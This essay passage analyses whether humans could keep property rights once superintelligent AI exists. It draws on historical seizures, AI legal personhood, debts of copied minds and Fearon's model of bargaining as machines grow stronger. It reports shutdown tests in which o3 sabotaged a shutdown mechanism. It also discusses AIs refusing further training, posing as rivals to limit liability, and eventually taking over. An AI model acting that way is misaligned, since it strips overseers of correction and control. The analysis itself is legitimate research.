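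The people who designed the reforms also had little of their own at stake. The American occupiers did not own Japanese rice fields, and Taiwan's rulers had recently arrived from mainland China. Both gained the support of farmers who might otherwise have turned to communism. The landlords could do little to resist because they faced a foreign army in Japan and martial law in Taiwan. Production did not depend on the landlords either, since their tenants already did the farming.

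### Cherokee removal

The Cherokee seem to have done much of what Assadi recommends for coexisting peacefully with a stronger society. By the late 1820s they had farms, mills, a written constitution, courts and a newspaper. Some owned plantations and enslaved people, as their white neighbours did. Treaties with the United States guaranteed the land they had not given up.

Georgia wanted the Cherokee's land, and prospectors found gold there in the late 1820s. The state declared that its laws applied in Cherokee territory and barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in court. The Cherokee turned to the US Supreme Court, which refused in 1831 to hear their case because it did not regard them as a foreign nation. In *Worcester v. Georgia* the next year, the court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Neither Georgia nor President Andrew Jackson acted on the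 ruling. Georgia had already arranged to distribute the land to its white citizens by lottery.

In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees, who had no authority from their government, signed a treaty that exchanged the tribe's remaining eastern land for $5 million and territory in the west. The Senate ratified it by one vote despite a petition from thousands of Cherokees. Soldiers began rounding up the Cherokees in 1838. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 died in the camps and on the journey west.

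Assadi argues that this was a bad decision even for the United States. He thinks President Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy was better. Under that policy, Native Americans would switch from hunting to modern farming, and the government would acquire most of the land they no longer needed. Assadi told Filan that they might have needed only about a tenth of their land as farmers, and described the plan as a "semi-coerced sale". He says it was working for the Cherokee until settlers invaded their land and Jackson broke the government's agreements, which gave other tribes good reason to distrust American offers and fight.

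Jefferson, like Jackson, wanted Native Americans to give up land, and the two presidents' policies differed partly in speed. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would end Native American land claims within the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. Jefferson also hoped that debts to government trading posts would push Native leaders to sell land.

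Assadi's claim about the costs is better supported. The Seminoles of Florida resisted removal in a war that lasted from 1835 to 1842, killed about 1,500 American soldiers, and cost several times what the treaty promised the Cherokee. But the government bore these costs, and settlers and speculators received most of the benefit. Cotton farming spread over much of the land that Native Americans had lost across the South. White owners showed no sign of thinking their own titles had become less secure, and sales of federal land reached a record in 1836. As with the monasteries, the precedent frightened other members of the targeted group.

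Filan asked Assadi whether taking only part of a weaker group's property could be rational. Assadi agreed that it could, and that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though he didn't call it just. He said that if humans gave AIs no rights and eventually fought them, humans might end up somewhat like the Cherokee, with less than they were supposed to have but still with something. His argument is therefore against extermination and total expropriation, and it doesn't rule out forcing people to sell nine-tenths of their land.

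### Aboriginal Tasmanians

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that made sense for the takers. Britain founded a colony there in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island. Colonists wanted its grasslands for sheep. In the fighting of the 1820s and early 1830s, Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed several times as many Aboriginal people. Disease, abduction and hunger killed others. By the mid-1830s the government had moved most of the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island, where many soon died. Descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today, including those of women who had children with seal hunters.

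Assadi told Filan that two circumstances made Tasmania unusual. The island's small population had been cut off for some 10,000 years, leaving an enormous gap in technology, and the colonists and the Tasmanians had never belonged to the same system of property. His written claim that negotiation was impossible, because there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with, is too strong. From 1830 the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled across the island with Aboriginal companions and persuaded most of the remaining groups to stop fighting. Bargaining was possible, but nobody could make the colonists keep their side of a bargain.

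Resistance did make conquest harder. In 1830 the governor sent about 2,200 soldiers and settlers in a line across the settled districts to drive Aboriginal people out, and they captured only two. The colony took years to end the war, but winning gave it an island's worth of pasture.

Colonists had no reason to see the seizure of Aboriginal land as a threat to their own farms, because their titles came from Crown grants and colonial law did not recognize Aboriginal people as owners. The High Court of Australia did not recognize native title until 1992. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example of a farmer who takes eggs from his hen, but in Australia the law denied ownership to human beings.

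### What separates the cases

How far fear spread depended partly on how clearly the victims differed from other owners. Lay landowners could tell themselves apart from monks, and white settlers from Cherokees. In Russia, the group of victims kept growing until it included owners of small workshops and ordinary peasants. In the earlier calculation, p, the added risk of being next, was high for anyone in the victims' group and close to zero for most people outside it. But a clear boundary doesn't explain why the Indian princes kept their lands under British rule, since they were easy to identify too.

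| Owners | Shared a legal system with the takers | Useful to the takers | Able to resist | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian peasants | Yes, until decrees overrode it | Yes, as food producers | Yes, by hiding grain and rebelling | The right to sell grain, after 1921 |
| Indian princes before 1947 | Partly, through treaties | Yes, as local rulers and allies | Yes | Most of their estates |
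| English monasteries | Yes | Not in the king's view | Briefly | Pensions for monks |
| Japanese and Taiwanese landlords | Yes | No | No | Small holdings and some compensation |
| Cherokee | Partly, through treaties and courts | Very little | Not enough | Money and land in the west |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | No | No | For a few years | Almost nothing |

The monasteries and the landlords were part of a shared property system, which Assadi emphasizes, but they still lost most of what they owned. The shared system seems to have affected how they lost it. Monks received pensions and Taiwanese landlords received shares, whereas Tasmanians got no payment for their island. These losses didn't require a large gap in ability, since an abbot was as capable as the courtier who bought his fields.

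Usefulness to stronger parties and the ability to resist them are better guides to how much weaker owners kept. The peasants and the princes had both advantages, and they kept or recovered the most. The two usually appear together in these cases, so we can't tell which matters more. Humans living alongside superintelligences might be neither useful to them nor able to resist them.

Assadi ends his account of the fear of being next with Martin Niemöller, the German pastor whose famous lines begin with other people's arrests and end with his own. Niemöller had supported Hitler, but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his congregation. He learned that persecution can spread from one group to another. But the Nazi government also forced Jewish owners to sell their businesses for far less than they were worth, and many other Germans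 eagerly bought them, which shows that people can see a group lose everything and treat it as an opportunity.

### Human takers and machine takers

In all these cases, the people who took property were human, and others in their society could sometimes shame them. The bill that authorized the removal of Native Americans passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97, after a campaign by opponents who thought it dishonourable. Machines might not feel shame, but they might also lack the racial hatred that Assadi blames for Jackson's policy, so it's hard to say whether they would treat weaker owners better or worse.

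The takers also could not copy themselves. The Mongols needed Chinese farmers because there were too few Mongols to farm China, and Georgia could settle Cherokee land only as fast as people could move there and raise families. Software that could copy itself would face neither limit, so a loss of confidence among other owners would have to be larger to outweigh what it gained by taking property. But machines that think quickly and expect to exist for centuries might care more than a 16th-century king did about setting a precedent that could later be used against them.

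These cases are not a random sample. Assadi chose some because they illustrate his argument, and critics chose others because they are notorious. Historians write much more about seizures than about the years when a majority could have taken a minority's farms and didn't, so a list of famous cases makes seizures look more common than they were. The list can also make them look less common, because a people completely destroyed by its conquerors may leave no record of what it owned. The proportion of owners in the table who kept their property is therefore very weak evidence about the odds that humans would keep theirs.

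## Whether machines and copied minds can be owners

An English abbey could keep its land for centuries after the monks who acquired it had died, so an owner need not be human. But anyone with a claim against an abbey could find its abbot, and the land could not be moved. An AI or an upload may have no officers and no body, and may exist in any number of copies. Its property is secure only if others can tell which mind owns it, and they have little reason to rely on its promises unless someone is bound to keep them.

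### What an owner needs

A buyer has to know that whoever is selling a field is the same owner who acquired it, and a lender has to be able to find the borrower when the loan falls due. A human can nearly always be identified and found by their body, and a company by its entry in an official register. A company can replace every shareholder, manager and employee and still owe its old debts, because its register entry stays the same.

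An owner must also be able to make decisions or have someone else make them. A baby can inherit a house, but a guardian has to manage it for her. *Legal Personhood for Models Novelli et al and Mocanu*, an essay on legal status for AI, compares legal persons to overlapping circles, because adults, children and companies each have rights and duties that the others lack. A legislature could let an AI hold a bank account without letting it borrow or vote.

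Owners also have to answer for the harm they do. Salib told Filan that American law mostly deters people by making them pay or by locking them up, and neither threat means much to an AI with no money and no body. If an AI had savings, courts could take an amount that fit the offence. Salib adds that the law need not let AIs declare bankruptcy. An AI that did more damage than it could pay for would then keep paying from its future earnings. This would not help the victims of an AI that had become obsolete and earned nothing.

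Filan suggested making each AI buy liability insurance from the company that built it, which would give the company a reason to build safe AIs. Salib replied that an AI would pay almost anything for its freedom, so the company could charge far too much if it were the only insurer. Competition among insurers would solve that problem, but the company would then have less reason to be careful. Salib would make the AI liable for most of the harm it causes, since the company could no longer control it. The company might still have to pay if it had trained the AI carelessly.

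### AI systems under present law

People and companies currently own AIs through their rights in the software and the machines that run it. Salib says that if a future model had coins in a digital wallet, they would by default belong to the company that made the model. American courts have also ruled that an AI cannot be the inventor on a patent or the author of a copyrighted work.

Some American states have moved to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah passed one in 2024 that forbids government bodies to grant or recognize AI personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, was broader. It proposed to stop AI systems from owning or controlling property and from managing companies, and to make humans and organizations responsible for any harm the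 systems caused.

A ban on AI personhood does not prevent software from running a company, because the company is already a legal person. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argues that existing American law allows this for a limited liability company, whose owners are called members. A founder sets up the company as its only member, signs an agreement that it will do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns. Under the model statute that many states have adopted, a company with no members normally dissolves after 90 days, but Bayern reads this as a default that the agreement can override. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this reading. The method doesn't work for an ordinary corporation in Delaware, whose directors have to be human.

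Shruti Rajagopalan objects to this kind of arrangement in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She points out that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders. Her examples include Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf, an Islamic endowment. When one of these breaks the law, a court can question, prosecute or replace the humans in charge. An AI agent can act without a human officeholder, so she thinks legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing it.

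On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). Pearson (2026), in *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, reports that human shareholders would be optional and that President Javier Milei considers limited liability essential to such companies. Limited liability means that owners can lose no more than they invested. The Future of Life Institute explains that before it existed, investors wanted close control over any company they put money into, so few companies had more than a handful of owners. A company without shareholders has no investors to reassure, so limited liability would mainly shift losses to its creditors and victims.

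The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it. This is a problem for any plan to control AIs by giving them something to lose. An AI with a healthy business has a reason to obey the law, but one about to lose everything may have nothing more to fear from breaking it.

### Control without title

People have long managed money they did not own. In ancient Rome, a slave could run a shop with a fund called a *peculium*. The master owned the fund and could take it back, but the slave's creditors could sue the master for up to the fund's value.

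AI agents are in a similar position. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while humans owned the business, filled the shelves and bore the losses. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, although it could not legally own the gift.

Digital currency can separate control from legal ownership even further, because whoever knows the secret key can spend the money. If only an AI knew the key, a court that ruled against it might be unable to collect. But the AI would have no court to turn to if another AI stole the key, so it would possess the money without having property rights to it.

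### One debtor becomes ten

Suppose an upload has $1 million and owes $500,000, and then makes nine copies of itself. All ten minds remember earning the money and signing for the loan. The law could divide everything equally, leave everything with the original, or make all ten joint owners who are each liable for the whole debt.

| | Equal division | Ownership by the original | Joint ownership and liability |
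|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $100,000 each | $1 million for the original, nothing for the copies | $1 million in common |
| Whom the lender can pursue | Each mind for $50,000 | The original for $500,000 | Any mind, for up to the full $500,000 |
| Who is most at risk | The lender | The copies and anyone they harm | The more careful minds |

With equal division, none of the ten has to cover another's debts. Suppose each mind bets its $100,000 on a coin toss, and five win. Each winner repays its $50,000 debt and has $150,000 left. The losers have nothing, so the lender loses $250,000. The ten minds now have $750,000 in total, compared with $500,000 before the bets. If the upload had made the same ten bets without copying itself, it would have to repay the whole loan out of its winnings.

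Dividing money equally between an upload and its copies also gives thieves a reason to steal backups. A thief who ran a stolen backup would create a copy with a claim to half of the upload's money, and could then force that copy to hand the money over.

If the original keeps everything, the lender has the same debtor as before. But an upload that has ever moved to a new computer is itself a copy, so it may be hard to say which of the ten is the original. All ten would know the same passwords, so the first to reach the bank could empty the account. The original could also send penniless copies to do dangerous work, and the victims of an accident could collect nothing from the copy responsible. Or it could give a copy the $1 million and keep the debt. Creditors can already ask courts to undo transfers meant to cheat them, but they would have to find the copy before it spent the money or gave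 it to another.

Joint ownership is safest for the lender but riskier for the minds, because each can lose money through the others' actions. If one of the ten spends $100,000 of the common money on something worth only $20,000 to it, it still gains, because it pays only $10,000 of the cost. The other nine have the same incentive, so they are likely to do it too. A mind could also lose everything because of a crime committed by a copy it had not spoken to for twenty years.

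A combination would avoid some of these problems. Every copy could be liable for the full amount of any debt the upload owed before copying, but only for its own debts afterwards. The lender could then collect its full $500,000 from the five winners of the coin tosses, and the bets would no longer pay. Similarly, when a company splits up under European law, the resulting companies may be liable for one another's inherited debts.

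Companies already try to escape their debts by splitting. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson used a Texas law to divide a subsidiary in two, and one of the new companies took on its liabilities from lawsuits over talcum powder. That company filed for bankruptcy within days. An appeals court threw out the bankruptcy case in 2023 because Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund the new company, so it wasn't in financial distress. An upload that left its debts with one copy might not promise to fund that copy.

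Rules about debt don't cover the cost of supporting new minds. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that reproductive freedom would have to work differently for beings that can multiply so fast. No society could guarantee an income to every mind and also let anyone make unlimited copies. It could instead require whoever makes a copy to give it enough to live on. If each mind had to start with $60,000 after debts, the upload in the example could make at most seven copies, because its $500,000 would be enough for only eight minds, including itself.

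### Which copies count as one owner

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who asks an AI to speed up her home internet. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and enlists models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to her door because one of these AIs has used a defence contractor's network without permission. The copies that did the work no longer exist, and no surviving AI admits to approving it.

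To hold a human responsible, investigators need to know whom the AIs were working for. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity. To deter the AIs themselves, courts also need thick identity, which means grouping AIs by the goals they share. Suppose Anna is always blamed for what her twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if the twins care only that at least one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings so that no court can take them. Courts should therefore treat twins as one agent only if they share a goal.

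Whether copied minds can be owners depends partly on whether each copy wants to achieve its goals personally. A woman who wants to climb Kilimanjaro wouldn't be satisfied if her friend climbed it instead, and might not be satisfied if her copy did. Copies of a human would probably each want a good life for themselves, so they could soon become rivals over money. An AI that wanted only to find prime numbers might not care which copy found them.

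Arbel and colleagues describe shutdown tests by Palisade Research that offer some evidence about how AIs regard their copies. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Perhaps they treated other copies as partial substitutes for themselves, but the warning may also have led them to imitate stories about machines that fight for survival.

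Nobody can observe an AI's goals directly, and a group of AIs with a common goal would have good reason to pose as rivals if that limited the group's liability. Salib told Filan that the law could look for a workable unit without deciding what "one AI" is. Households once held property as a unit, with the father in control, and he thinks that system worked but that individual ownership is better. He expects that a group of AIs would work reasonably well as one owner if they wanted similar things and dealt with each other often. Filan suggested that it also matters how well they can communicate. Salib agreed, because otherwise one part of the group could be responsible for contracts signed by another part that it couldn't coordinate with.

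### Companies that humans own and AIs run

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AIs would run. The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key for signing the company's actions, and only signed actions would count as the company's own. The manager could issue keys with narrower powers, so that one copy of the AI could spend up to $100 and another could only view the accounts. A bank would check the key without working out which AI was using it, and investigators could later trace a payment back to the company and its human owner.

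This solves much of the problem of thin identity. To solve the problem of thick identity, the plan relies on the AIs' need for money and computing power. A manager that gives a powerful key to an AI with different goals may lose the company's resources, so it has a reason to choose carefully. Companies that choose badly will tend to go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with consistent goals, and to avoid breaking the law because paying damages would leave them with less to spend.

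However, competition rewards companies for keeping their money, and some may do this by breaking the law without getting caught. A-corps could also multiply to limit their losses, as minds could. Arbel and colleagues think the costs of registering and funding each company would discourage this, but that would work only if those costs were high compared with what a company could gain by leaving a large debt unpaid.

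The A-corp also leaves the AIs in much the same position as a Roman slave with a *peculium*. If the human owners can take out the profits whenever they like, the AIs have less reason to save and less to lose if property rights collapse. But owners who can't take the profits have little reason to invest. An A-corp could therefore make AIs easier to sue without giving them the stake in the system that Assadi's argument requires.

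### Merging, backups and pauses

When two companies merge, the new company normally takes on the debts of both. The same rule for minds would stop debtors from escaping their debts by merging, but it could hurt careful lenders. Suppose one upload has $1 million and owes $500,000, and it merges with another that has nothing and owes $1 million. The merged mind has $1 million and owes $1.5 million, so it can pay each lender only two-thirds of what it is owed. The first lender loses about $167,000 because of a loan it had no part in. Lenders would probably insist on a right to approve any merger.

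Backups raise a similar problem. An upload could save a backup, borrow money and spend it, then delete itself and restart from the backup, which would have no memory of the loan. To prevent this, the backup would have to owe the whole debt. Treating it as an heir would not be enough, because heirs don't have to pay debts that the estate can't cover. The backup would also have to answer for any crime the upload had planned before saving it, because otherwise the upload could commit the crime at no risk to its future self.

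A mind that stops running for a century raises the opposite problem, because its wealth may keep growing while it does nothing. At 5% interest, $1 million becomes about $130 million in 100 years. American states take charge of bank accounts whose owners have been out of touch for several years, although the owners can usually reclaim the money. A paused mind would need a trustee to manage its property and defend it in court.

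Time limits on lawsuits would also need to change. If a debt expired after six years, a debtor could pause for seven and wake up free of it, having experienced no delay. The law could suspend the limit while a debtor was paused. Paused victims would be a harder problem. Salib explains that the time limit often starts when someone discovers an injury or reasonably could have, and that limits exist so that people can stop worrying about old claims. A victim paused for a century could discover nothing in that time, so those who dealt with her might never be safe from a lawsuit.

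### Minds on other people's machines

An upload that can't pay for computing time stops running, so whoever owns the computer has enormous power over it. The owner may also be able to copy the upload or read its passwords, and then spend its money. A right to own money is worth little without protection against this.

Bankruptcy law often lets debtors keep basic household goods and the tools of their trade. A similar rule could let a bankrupt mind keep enough hardware to stay alive. Running slowly would cost less, but at a thousandth of normal speed, a mind would experience less than nine hours in a year. A legislature would have to decide whether that speed was enough.

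The problem for an AI goes beyond who owns its hardware, because its maker also owns the software that makes it what it is. Filan asked whether a company could still sell access to an AI that had property rights, since such rights would seem to begin with a right to one's own body. Salib agreed that an AI with these rights could not be tied to its maker's machines or forced to do whatever work its maker chose. It would also need some protection against being turned off.

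Giving AIs rights would make them difficult to train. An AI's abilities grow gradually as its maker adjusts it, so at some point during training it might qualify for rights and refuse any further changes to its goals. This could limit AI abilities, which Salib thought might be good. Filan suggested that the maker could free the AI and continue training a copy. The freed AI would keep its goals, but it would soon have to compete with a stronger version of itself. Salib thought that the first such AIs might want humans to promise to stop making better ones.

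*Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AIs the autonomy they explicitly request, including ownership of themselves and the right to make contracts. If an explicit request became the threshold for these rights, companies would have a reason to train AIs not to ask.

### Who gets an AI's earnings

Today an AI's maker gets everything the AI earns. Like Assadi, Salib is open to a compromise in which the maker takes only a share. He suggests 15–20% of the AI's revenue until investors have received some multiple of their investment, and mentions the limit of 100 times that OpenAI once used for its early investors. Filan likes having a limit because a permanent share would work like a tax and prevent some trades between humans and AIs that were only just worth making.

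Whether 15% is enough depends on how long the AI stays useful. Suppose an AI costs $300 million to train and earns $200 million a year, after paying for its computers, until better models replace it three years later. A maker that owned it outright would get $600 million, a profit of $300 million. A 15% share would bring in only $90 million, and the maker would need half of the earnings to recover its costs. The AI would have to earn $4 billion, nearly seven times as much, for a 15% share to yield the same profit. The AI would also become obsolete long before it reached a limit of 100 times the investment.

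Assadi considered whether companies could treat the cost of training an AI as a signing bonus for a new employee. But his understanding was that training a model costs about as much as running it over its whole life, and he had never heard of a signing bonus that made up half of someone's pay. Filan wondered whether a company might build AIs simply because they would be good to trade with, but the company would pay the whole cost of building them while the benefits went to everyone.

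The maker's share of an AI's earnings would have to be high to make AIs worth building, but the more the maker takes, the less the AI saves and the less it has to lose by robbing humans. Copying makes this worse, because if only the original AI owed the maker a share, it could have copies do the work and keep what they earned.

### Whether free AIs would produce more

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs with rights would eventually produce enough extra wealth to make up for what they kept. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they compare company-owned AIs to serfs, slaves and other unfree workers. These workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, because someone else takes the proceeds. Their owners may also keep them from more valuable work elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, would not want its best model to work for Anthropic. Unfree workers also can't make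 binding contracts or pay damages, so the law has less influence over what they do.

Salib and Goldstein cite Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39–86% and its total output by almost 18%. In East Germany's planned economy, energy workers produced less than half as much as those in the West. Salib and Goldstein also mention private plots, which covered only about 3% of Soviet farmland but produced a large part of the country's food. That comparison is less convincing because the plots specialized in vegetables and livestock and often used fodder from the collective farms.

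It is unclear how much of this applies to machines. A landlord couldn't change what his serfs wanted, whereas a company can train an AI to want to work hard. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs will probably have some goals their makers didn't intend, and that current models already adjust their work to suit their goals. They also argue that AIs would be harder and more expensive to monitor and punish than humans. Their case is therefore strongest for badly aligned AIs. A company that could reliably train an AI to do its best would lose much less by keeping the AI's wages, though the AI might still end up in the wrong job.

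Salib and Goldstein imagine that AIs with rights consume half of the economy's output. Humans would then be better off once the economy was more than twice as big as it would have been without AI rights. If rights raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, this would take about 36 years. But the AIs' share might grow beyond half, and if it reached 90%, the economy would have to be ten times as big, which would take about 120 years at the same rates. Salib and Goldstein would address inequality by taxing the richest humans and AIs, which assumes that humans could still collect the tax.

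### Whether rights reward alignment

Assadi calls his proposal a conditional pause because companies would stop building AIs only if alignment turned out to be hard. The rule would have to apply everywhere, since Salib expects some companies to move abroad if one country gave AIs rights on its own.

Filan objected that companies already have a strong reason to align their AIs if the alternative is a revolt. Assadi replied that each company does too little about the danger because everyone else shares it. His example was Nat Turner's 1831 rebellion in Virginia, after which the state legislature debated abolishing slavery. Someone in that debate compared keeping slaves to running a tiger farm, which might be profitable for the farmer but endangers the neighbours.

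Suppose a company could spend $10 million to make its AI more trustworthy, and this would reduce the chance of a revolt by 0.1 percentage points. If a revolt would cost the world $100 billion, the work is worth $100 million to the world. But if the company would bear only 1% of the damage, the work is worth just $1 million to the company, so it won't do it. If AIs owned their wages and the same work led the AI to give its maker another $20 million, the company would do it.

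But the company earns that money by making the AI generous to the company, and such an AI might not be safe for anyone else. It could cheat its customers and send the proceeds to its maker. For wage rights to reward the kind of alignment that humans in general need, the law would also have to make the AI or its maker pay for harm to other people, and someone would have to be able to identify the copy responsible.

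## Who would enforce property rights and who could change them

In Tegmark's libertarian utopia, a human who loses her field to one superintelligence can appeal only to the others, because nobody else is strong enough to help her. Tegmark explains that powerful parties might accept an enforcer because every member of a large group can gain by giving up some power to a higher level that punishes cheaters. Citizens do this with governments, and the cells of a body do it with the immune system, which kills cells that turn cancerous. But he doesn't mention any police or courts among the machines in the libertarian utopia.

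### Competing protection agencies

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked how enforcement could arise among people who start without a government. At first they might form groups whose members all answer one another's calls for help. This would be inconvenient, because everyone would always be on call and any quarrelsome member could summon the rest. Some people would therefore start selling protection. These agencies would investigate clients' complaints before acting on them, if only to avoid pointless fights.

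Nozick considers three outcomes when two protection agencies reach different verdicts in a dispute between their clients and fight over it. One agency may win every battle, so the loser's clients switch to it. Each may win the battles near its own headquarters, so clients move or switch agencies until there is a border between them. Or the two may be evenly matched, grow tired of fighting, and agree to obey a common court. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system. Nozick thinks this market differs from others because the value of protection depends on how strong everyone else's protector is, so the second-best agency is of little use against clients of the best.

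Agencies can also merge. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to political thinkers, explains that a merger violates nobody's rights because nobody has to join an agency. A government that enforced only property rights would therefore have no competition law to stop two superintelligences from combining, even though rivalry among superintelligences is one of the few things that might protect a human owner.

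The economist Murray Rothbard was more hopeful than Nozick. He thought honest agencies could keep competing indefinitely and could jointly suppress any that sold protection to criminals. According to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia: Individualist Anarchism vs. Minimal State*, an essay on their disagreement, Rothbard saw a problem only if an agency or coalition tried to become the sole supplier. That case matters most with superintelligences. Nozick mentions that other agencies could unite against an outlaw agency, or people could refuse to deal with its clients. He doubts that a boycott would work unless very little could be kept secret. He adds that an agency that plundered openly would have a harder time than a state, because its victims would feel no duty to cooperate. Machines that needed nothing from humans, however, could do without their cooperation.

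The common court is the outcome most like Tegmark's world. The court lasts only while the agencies remain evenly matched, and software could upset that balance quickly, since a winner could run copies of itself on the computers it captured. Tegmark observes that better transport and communication have led to coordination over ever larger distances. He thinks a single world government would probably be stable even with present technology, if the world could establish one. Humans therefore have little reason to count on a lasting balance, though none of this shows that the machines would end up with one ruler.

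### What a dominant agency owes outsiders

Nozick uses the term "independents" for people who belong to no protective agency. A dominant agency will forbid them to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. In his view everyone may resist unreliable punishment, so the agency claims no special right to do this. But only the dominant agency is strong enough to enforce such a ban against everyone, which gives it a monopoly in practice.

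The ban leaves independents unable to threaten anyone who wrongs them, even though their methods might never have harmed an innocent person. Nozick argues that those who benefit from the ban must compensate them for this disadvantage, and that the cheapest way is to protect them against the agency's own clients. The agency may charge them part of the cost. If the simplest policy costs 100, and an independent would have spent 30 on defending himself and can comfortably spare another 20, the agency must provide the remaining 50.

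This would oblige the strong to protect weak outsiders without any appeal to charity. But what the agency owes depends on what the ban takes away. A human who could never have punished a superintelligence loses almost nothing when the agency forbids her to try, so on this reasoning the agency owes her very little. The duty is also moral, and nobody could enforce it against the dominant agency.

Mises Wire objects that Nozick ends his account at a point that suits his argument. If clients keep joining the winning agency, everyone should eventually belong to it, leaving no independents to compensate. Among machines, the process might well stop before it included humans, if humans could not afford the fees or offer anything else the agency wanted.

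Nozick also considered whether beings far above humans would have the same duties towards humans that humans have towards each other. People generally think it wrong to sacrifice one human for another. This could be because no one may sacrifice a human for anyone's sake, or because humans may be sacrificed only for beings of a higher kind. These two views give the same answer in every situation humans have faced, so ordinary moral judgements can't show which is right. Nozick imagines visitors from another planet who claim to have passed through fourteen further stages of moral development. They say they can't explain these stages to humans, but have learned from them that they may sacrifice humans to preserve their own higher capacities. Nozick leaves the question open. A superintelligence that had learned its morality from human writing could find support there for either view.

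### Promises from a party that will be stronger later

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly and some peaceful bargain would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that they may be unable to commit to the bargain. He imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again for many years doesn't help, because the one who is shot dead can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's plan tries to avoid this problem by making continued trade worth more than a successful attack.

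A change in strength creates a similar problem even if neither side can gain from surprise. Suppose humans and machines share an income of 100 in each of two periods. The machines would have a 20% chance of winning a war in the first period and a 90% chance in the second. The winner takes all the income from then on, and the war costs each side 5.

By the second period, humans would have a 10% chance of winning 100 in a war and would lose 5 by fighting, so they can expect only 5. The machines can therefore demand 95, and humans will give in. The most that the machines can credibly offer in return for peace is to let humans have everything in the first period.

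| | Humans' total | Machines' total |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 155 | 35 |
| Humans receive 100, then 5 | 105 | 95 |
| Humans receive 80 in each period | 160 | 40 |

Humans do better by attacking at once than by accepting the machines' best credible offer. Both sides would prefer the agreement in the last row to war, but the machines would break it in the second period by demanding 95 instead of 20.

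The two sides in this example agree about their chances and understand each other's motives perfectly. Fearon points out that the declining side attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. If the machines' chance of winning rose only to 40%, humans could expect 55 in the second period. Added to the 100 from the first, that would equal what they expect from war, so they would have no reason to fight.

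In Fearon's general model, the periods continue for ever. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising side's chances of winning in this period and the next, and let δ be the present value of one unit of income in the next period. Let c be the declining side's cost of war, measured in periods of total income. The declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose that each period is a year, δ is 0.95, and war would cost humans one year's income. The right-hand side is then 0.0025. If the machines' chance of winning is 20% this year, it can rise to about 21.3% next year without giving humans a reason to attack. If it rose as fast as this condition allows every year, it would reach 90% in about 26 years.

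A slow takeoff could therefore prevent a war, but the machines could still end up demanding nearly everything humans own. They would have to make large concessions in the early years, so people alive at the start would receive most of the compensation, while their grandchildren would own whatever the machines let them keep.

The same reasoning applies among machines, because a superintelligence that expects a rival's next version to overtake it has a reason to attack now. It may apply to governments even earlier. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that pre-emptive war is a significant risk as one state approaches superintelligence, because that state could not credibly promise the others to use its power with restraint.

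An advantage to attacking first can rule out a peaceful settlement. Suppose whichever side attacks first wins 70% of the time, the prize is worth 100, and each side loses 5 in the fighting. Each side can then expect 65 from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 gives both of them that much. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone often cause wars, because Europe's leaders believed in them strongly in 1914 but had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages leave fewer acceptable bargains, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

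Sales can shift power too. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to demand more. Both countries suffered heavy losses in the war that followed. Powell (2006) shows that such bargains involve the same basic mechanism as first strikes and attacks on rising powers. Humans who sold land to machines for power stations and chip factories would face the same problem, because every sale would strengthen the buyer in the next negotiation.

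### Ways to make a promise binding

In the two-period example, machines gain 75 by breaking the agreement. A remedy has to make the breach impossible or penalize them by more than 75.

One proposal is for machines to share their source code. An AI might show that its program would never demand more than 20, or that it would keep an agreement with anyone whose program did the same. Humans would need to be able to check this in the first period, while they could still refuse to stand aside. They would also need to know that the code they saw was the code running, and that the AI could not later rewrite it or build a successor without the restriction. Publishing the code of present AI systems would not be enough, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can understand just by reading them. Machines might become good at checking one another long before humans could check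 them.

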